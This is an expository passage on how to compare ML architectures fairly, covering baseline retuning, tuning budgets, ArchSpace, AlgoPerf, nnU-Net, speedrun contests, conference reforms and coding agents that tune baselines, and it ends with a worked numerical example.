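Memory matters most when a language model generates text. A transformer stores information about every earlier token and reads all of it again for each new one, so it slows down as the text grows. A recurrent network such as xLSTM instead keeps a summary that stays the same size. With short prompts, transformers and xLSTMs of the same size were about equally fast on a single GPU. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM took 30–50% less time to produce its first token. The largest xLSTM tested produced each later token faster than the smallest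 transformer did.

A faster architecture can be a real improvement even when its accuracy is only equal or slightly lower, as with ModernBERT, but a speed comparison needs equally good software for both models. Training compute can differ even more than speed. Harsy and colleagues spent about 12,500 GPU-hours pretraining their final transformer and about 500 on their final convolutional network, which was still better at segmentation.

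## What a sound comparison requires

Researchers can prevent most of the errors described so far, often without much extra computation. The table compares the computation each rule requires with what researchers need to tune and train only their own model.

| Rule | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the baseline | An old recipe or a copied mistake lowers its score | One training run per baseline and data set |
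| State the tuning budget and give every model the same one | Extra trials raise the new model's score | More trials for the baseline, or fewer for the new model |
| Publish the search space | A search that misses a model's best settings passes for thorough tuning | Almost nothing |
| Tune each architecture's recipe | A recipe that suits one architecture holds the other back | A separate search for each, usually the largest expense |
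| Test the new model without its new component | The component gets credit for other changes | One more model to tune and train |
| Repeat the final runs with several seeds | A lucky run looks like an improvement | Three to five times as many final runs |
| Compare at several scales | A gain that shrinks or grows with size goes unnoticed | Little for smaller sizes, a lot for larger ones |
| Keep the test set out of tuning | Settings that happen to suit the test examples inflate the score | Some training data, which becomes the validation set |

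Retraining old models often takes less compute than one might expect because they tend to be small. In the medical benchmark by Isensee and colleagues, the original nnU-Net took 9 GPU-hours to train, while the slowest version of MedNeXt took 233.

Matching the tuning budget doesn't have to raise the total number of trials. A group that can run 60 trials can run 20 on each of three models instead of all 60 on its own model. By the expected-maximum formula, this lowers its own model's expected best score by only about 0.45 standard deviations.

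### ArchSpace: five budgets and three levels of tuning

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that builds several of these rules into one procedure for language models. Someone with a new design first posts a proposal that names the change, the baseline and the planned experiments. After a public discussion, they run the experiments and submit their code, settings, training logs and results, including failed trials. Reviewers check whether the results support the conclusion, and an accepted design can become a baseline for later ones. Because the plan is public before the experiments begin, contributors can't easily choose a flattering baseline afterwards.

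The new design and its baseline train on the same text and are evaluated on the same validation text. The first phase compares them at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Within each budget, a larger model trains on less text.

Contributors choose how much to tune. The run counts below follow from the numbers of model sizes and settings that Wang and colleagues suggest. The GPU-hours are calculated at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100 chip.

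| What contributors tune | Training runs | Total operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: they reuse the baseline's best settings | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 100 |
| Model size and amount of text | 20–30 | 6–9 × 10²⁰ | 400–600 |
| Also learning rate and batch size | 320–480 | 9–14 × 10²¹ | 6,400–9,600 |

If contributors tune nothing, the new architecture has to run with settings that suit the older model. The comparison then favors the older model, which is the reverse of the usual bias. A win for the new architecture is therefore convincing, but a loss may only mean that the settings were wrong for it.

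The four smaller budgets together add only 44% to the compute needed for the largest, so testing for a trend takes fairly little extra. For the level that needs the least compute, contributors fit a scaling curve to the five losses by estimating the irreducible loss, a multiplier and the scaling exponent. With three unknowns, five measurements are barely enough to check whether the curve has the right shape.

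Wang and colleagues had far more runs for their own two baselines. They tested the resulting predictions on four larger runs, at up to about ten times the largest budget, and the predicted losses were off by 0.32% on average. By the estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, that difference in loss corresponds to about 6% in computation, so the predictions are too imprecise to show whether a design is 5% more efficient.

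In the second phase, models with a billion weights train on about 150 billion tokens and then on 10 billion tokens of longer texts. Contributors test them on tasks such as mathematics and question answering. This phase shows whether a gain lasts through longer training.

The platform's two baselines are Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Qwen3.5 has one full-attention layer for every three layers that keep a fixed-size running summary, while OLMo3 has one for every three layers that attend only to nearby words. Wang and colleagues tuned both in the first phase but only Qwen3.5 in the second, pretraining it 11 times with different learning rates and batch sizes. The best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one. They then trained OLMo3 with Qwen3.5's recipe, without tuning it for OLMo3.

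After both stages of training, Qwen3.5 averaged 46.3 on the general benchmarks and OLMo3 averaged 40.5. Wang and colleagues don't use these scores to rank the two designs, and they note that OLMo3 also had about 16% less computation. But anyone who compares a carefully tuned design with the published OLMo3 score will be using an undertuned baseline. Tuning might not close the whole gap, because Qwen3.5's 11 pretraining runs ended within 1% of one another in loss, while OLMo3's loss was 2% above the best of them.

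People take the shortcut to save compute. The search for Qwen3.5's recipe took 1.6 × 10²² operations, or about 11,000 GPU-hours at the same rate. One run of OLMo3 with the finished recipe took less than a tenth of that.

The search also showed that comparing unfinished runs can give the wrong ranking. Models with low learning rates were ahead for most of the training, but a higher rate did better once the schedule reduced it at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore compare only completed runs.

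### AlgoPerf: fixed rules for tuning

AlgoPerf is a contest for training algorithms. Contestants can change the optimizer, the schedule and the strength of regularization, but the networks and data are fixed. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), Dahl, Schneider and colleagues explain that they chose a contest because each group then tries to make its own method work as well as possible, and the results become baselines for everyone else.

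The contest has eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation, and scores algorithms by training time on a fixed machine with eight V100 GPUs. Its main version works as follows:

1. Contestants submit an algorithm and a single search space for all eight tasks.
2. For each task, the organizers draw 20 settings from the search space and train the network with each.
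3. They select the setting that reaches a target score on the validation set fastest.
4. They record how long the same setting took to reach a target on the test set.
5. They do all this five times and use the median time.

Every algorithm gets the same number of trials, its search space is public, and the test score is not used to choose the settings. Contestants may have tuned their search space to the eight tasks, so Dahl and colleagues also prepared three variants of each task, with changes such as a different activation function. The organizers draw one variant per task after submissions close. An algorithm that fails on the variant gets no credit for the original task.

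To set the targets, Dahl and colleagues gave four standard optimizers 200 trials each, then reran the best configuration with 20 seeds and took the median validation score, so that a lucky run couldn't determine them. These trials also show why each architecture needs its own training recipe. ResNet-50 did best using gradient descent with momentum, and a vision transformer did best using NadamW, a relative of AdamW. Both reached a validation error of 22.5%. If both had used momentum, the transformer would have clearly lost, with an error of 24.5%.

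The final score depends on each algorithm's time relative to the fastest one on the same task:

*r* = (algorithm's time) / (fastest time)

score = average over tasks of max(0, (4 − *r*)/3)

The fastest algorithm on a task gets 1 point, one that takes twice as long gets two-thirds of a point, and one that takes four times as long gets nothing.

In a separate contest, algorithms must set their own hyperparameters during the timed run, with no outside tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports the first results, from 18 submissions by 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won the main contest, and Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no preset learning-rate schedule, won the self-tuning one. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports the October 2026 results, in which an updated Schedule-Free AdamW again came first, this time among 13 self-tuning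 submissions. A submission whose settings made it effectively ordinary AdamW came second, so a well-configured old method still beat most of its newer rivals.

A comparison this rigorous takes a lot of compute. The time limits for the eight tasks add up to 116 hours, and the main contest allows 100 runs of each task, so one submission can use up to about 93,000 GPU-hours, not counting the variants. The self-tuning contest needs only five runs per task but triples the time limit, so a submission there can use up to about 14,000 GPU-hours.

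### Baselines that configure themselves

In medical imaging, nnU-Net automates much of the tuning, so researchers don't have to adapt the baseline by hand. Isensee and colleagues argue that equal tuning budgets are not enough if people do the tuning, because manual adjustment is error-prone and papers rarely explain how to adapt a method to new data. They want developers to build new networks into software like nnU-Net.

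They also released versions of nnU-Net for three memory budgets, so that researchers can compare new networks with a baseline of similar size. On kidney tumors, a large MedNeXt scored 88.3%, 2.2 points better than the original nnU-Net. But the largest new version of nnU-Net, which takes about as long to train as that MedNeXt, scored 88.7%. Even against this larger baseline, MedNeXt still led on four of the six data sets.

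The results of automatic configuration depend on the quality of its rules. The rival software Auto3DSeg also configures itself and had helped teams win recent competitions, but all three of its networks scored below the original nnU-Net on average. nnU-Net's rules might also suit convolutional networks better than other architectures. Isensee and colleagues answer that a convolutional network did best within Auto3DSeg too.

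### Living leaderboards and speed contests

Ritzert's leaderboard website has a page for each paper that compares its results with those of the three best methods on the same data set. The page also adds results for a GCN and a plain network that ignores the graph's links, if the paper omits them. This lets readers spot weak baselines, which by his count two-thirds of the papers have. The site covers only papers whose source files are public, and its scores still come from many different training recipes.

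Speed contests reward people for improving a known method. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss on eight H100 GPUs. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, ideas from this contest, such as the Muon optimizer, have spread to much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

*Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) introduces a similar contest for transformers that learn from artificial tables and then make predictions about real ones. The target is the average score of a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, on 38 classification tasks. Eight records cut the training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92. The largest step, from 54.4 minutes to 10.1, combined a higher learning rate, faster attention code, lower numerical precision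 and a wider network.

Such a record doesn't show how much of the 81-fold speedup came from the architecture, the training recipe or the code. The starting point was also easy to beat, because it was based on code its developers had kept simple for teaching.

Luck can also affect records under these rules. A new record has to beat the previous one with the same seed, and the official time is the median of several reruns. Taking the median evens out differences in computer speed but not the luck of the seed. Öztürk and colleagues checked that the gains last beyond the target. After about 71 minutes of training, the fastest version scored about 0.82 and the original 0.807, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

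### Changing what conferences publish

These systems help researchers who want a fair comparison, but bold claims still make a paper easier to publish. Oh proposes that authors match their wording to their evidence. They would write that the model with the best average "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of calling it the state of the art, and would report how many tasks it wins. Reviewers would check the wording and stop demanding that every paper beat the latest model.

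Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't solve the problem. On MMLU, Oh found about as many fragile comparisons with all 57 subjects as with 7. They were most common among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to claim the state of the art. The error measure matters too. For the same forecasting models and data, 62% of comparisons were fragile with absolute errors and 75% with squared errors.

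Like Lin, Oh sees a collective action problem, and he wants conferences to set the standard. He points to medicine, where checklists for reporting clinical trials improved practice without requiring new experiments. But his checks use only the final scores, so a model can pass them all even if the baseline it is compared with was undertuned. A carefully worded claim also has to describe how the baseline was trained.

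*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that major conferences help correct published papers by reviewing critiques under separate criteria, linking them to the original papers and letting the original authors respond. One of its examples is an optimizer that seemed to beat a standard one because its developers had tuned the baseline badly. The researcher who discovered this described it only on social media, because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

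One objection is that such a track would encourage hostile or trivial attacks. Critiques can also be wrong, and one group had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues, who mention that case, answer that reviewers should demand strong evidence and reject minor complaints. But their proposal would also favor critiques that change widely held beliefs, so a careful rerun that confirms a published result would still be hard to publish.

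### Cost, rich laboratories and young ideas

The strongest practical objection to these rules is that they favor laboratories with more computers. A university group may manage 100 GPU-hours for the smallest ArchSpace test but not the thousands needed to tune a new design fully. Shared baselines help because one group runs the search and others reuse the result. A cap on trials, as in AlgoPerf, also keeps a well-equipped group from winning by running more trials during the official tuning, though it can still use more compute to prepare its search space.

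Neither measure provides funding for large-scale runs. A small group can show that its design works at modest budgets and publish a prediction for larger ones, but it usually needs someone else to test it.

Strict comparisons could also lead researchers to drop good ideas too early. People have improved ResNet-50's training for a decade, so a new design with a few weeks of tuning may score below it and still be better in the long run. The early transformers for medical images scored below nnU-Net, but a later one matched the best convolutional networks. Distributed Shampoo may be another example. According to a post that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, a leading conference rejected it in 2021, four years before the report of its AlgoPerf win.

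A new idea shouldn't have to beat the best baseline to be published, but it should be compared with a strong one. Authors can report that their design is still behind a well-tuned older one and explain why it deserves more work, and reviewers can accept the paper for the idea. Publishing only winners would do more harm, because it would give authors a reason to keep their baselines weak.

### AI agents that tune models

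Building a strong baseline takes a lot of skilled labor, which AI agents can now partly replace. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave seven coding agents a simple baseline for each of seven machine-learning tasks. The agents had 40 to 120 minutes on one A100 GPU, without internet access, to train a better model. Each agent tried each task five times. The table shows the highest five-run average for four of the tasks.

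| Task | Baseline | Best agent's average | Score from earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs | 34.3% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| Predicting forest types from a table | 80.6% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| Classifying news articles | 79.3% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Forecasting transformer temperatures (error) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.375 |

The earlier scores come from different setups, and most of the baselines had trained for only five epochs, so they were easy to beat. Even so, an untuned baseline on a small task is now hard to excuse, because one attempt at all seven tasks takes at most seven GPU-hours.

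Some of these gains would not count as tuning. On an image-segmentation task, one agent built a network that averages its predictions over mirrored copies of the image. Another agent often combined several models into one. Researchers who let an agent strengthen a baseline have to decide which changes keep it the same model, and allow the same additions to both the baseline and the newer architecture. On four of the seven tasks, the final score was also measured on validation data that the agents had used while tuning.

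One apparent case of an old model catching up comes from the best of five runs, and that run trained on the validation data. In it, an agent using Kimi K2.6 trained DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, with a different loss and nearly matched the published score of a newer transformer. The agent's average of 0.385 was slightly worse than the untuned baseline.

The rule about equal budgets is harder to apply when agents do the tuning, because more trials did not mean better tuning. The agent with Qwen 3.6+ started the most training scripts, as many as 36 in one attempt, but had the lowest average improvement, while the agent with Claude Opus 4.7 started the fewest and had the highest. A fairer test would give the same agent the same time with each architecture. Even then, the agent may do better with a familiar design, because published recipes are probably in its training data. METR raises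 a similar concern about the nanoGPT speedrun, where AI agents had received credit for four recent records by April 2026.

Agents therefore weaken the cost objection for small experiments, and today's agents are probably better than the ones Kampa and colleagues tested in April. Agents save less on large models, where most of the cost is computation. Using agents also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because authors can use them to tune their own model harder too.

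### A worked example: a gain of 1.2 points

Suppose researchers introduce an image classifier with a new kind of layer and a redesigned first stage. Their paper lists its score as 81.2%, compared with 80.0% for an older network. (All the figures here are invented.) They copied the older network's score from an earlier paper. For their own network, they tried 60 configurations and reported the run with the highest test score.

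A second group checks the claim. It first retrains the old network with the new recipe. It then runs 20 trials to choose a recipe for each of three networks: the old one, the new one, and the new one with an ordinary layer in place of the new layer. It selects each recipe using photographs set aside from the training data. The group publishes the search space, so readers can see that no network's best learning rate lies at the edge of the range. Finally, it trains each network with five new seeds.

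| Step | Old network | New network without its layer | New network | New network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 80.0% | Not tested | 81.2% | 1.2 |
| Old network retrained | 80.4% | Not tested | 81.2% | 0.8 |
| 20 trials each | 80.7% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 0.4 |
| Average of five seeds | 80.60% | 80.90% | 81.04% | 0.44 |

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two averages is

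2.31 × 0.12 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.18

where 2.31 is the value from the *t*-distribution for two groups of five runs. The lead of 0.44 is well outside this margin. The redesigned first stage accounts for 0.30 of it, and the layer for 0.14, which could be chance.

The group then repeats the comparison with a quarter of the computation and with four times as much, retuning the learning rate each time with four trials per network. The layer adds nothing at the smaller size and 0.4 points at the larger one. If the margin of error is the same at the larger size, the layer does help in larger networks, which the original paper could not have shown.

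The original tuning used as much compute as 60 full-length runs at the original size. By the same measure, the second group uses 1 run to retrain the old network, 60 for tuning, 15 for new seeds, about 7 for the smaller networks and 108 for the larger ones. The whole check takes about three times as much compute as the original tuning, or 38% more if the larger networks are left out.

The paper could then report that the new network beats the older one by about 0.4 points at the original size, mostly because of its first stage, and that the new layer helps when the network is larger. Claiming more would require results on other data sets.
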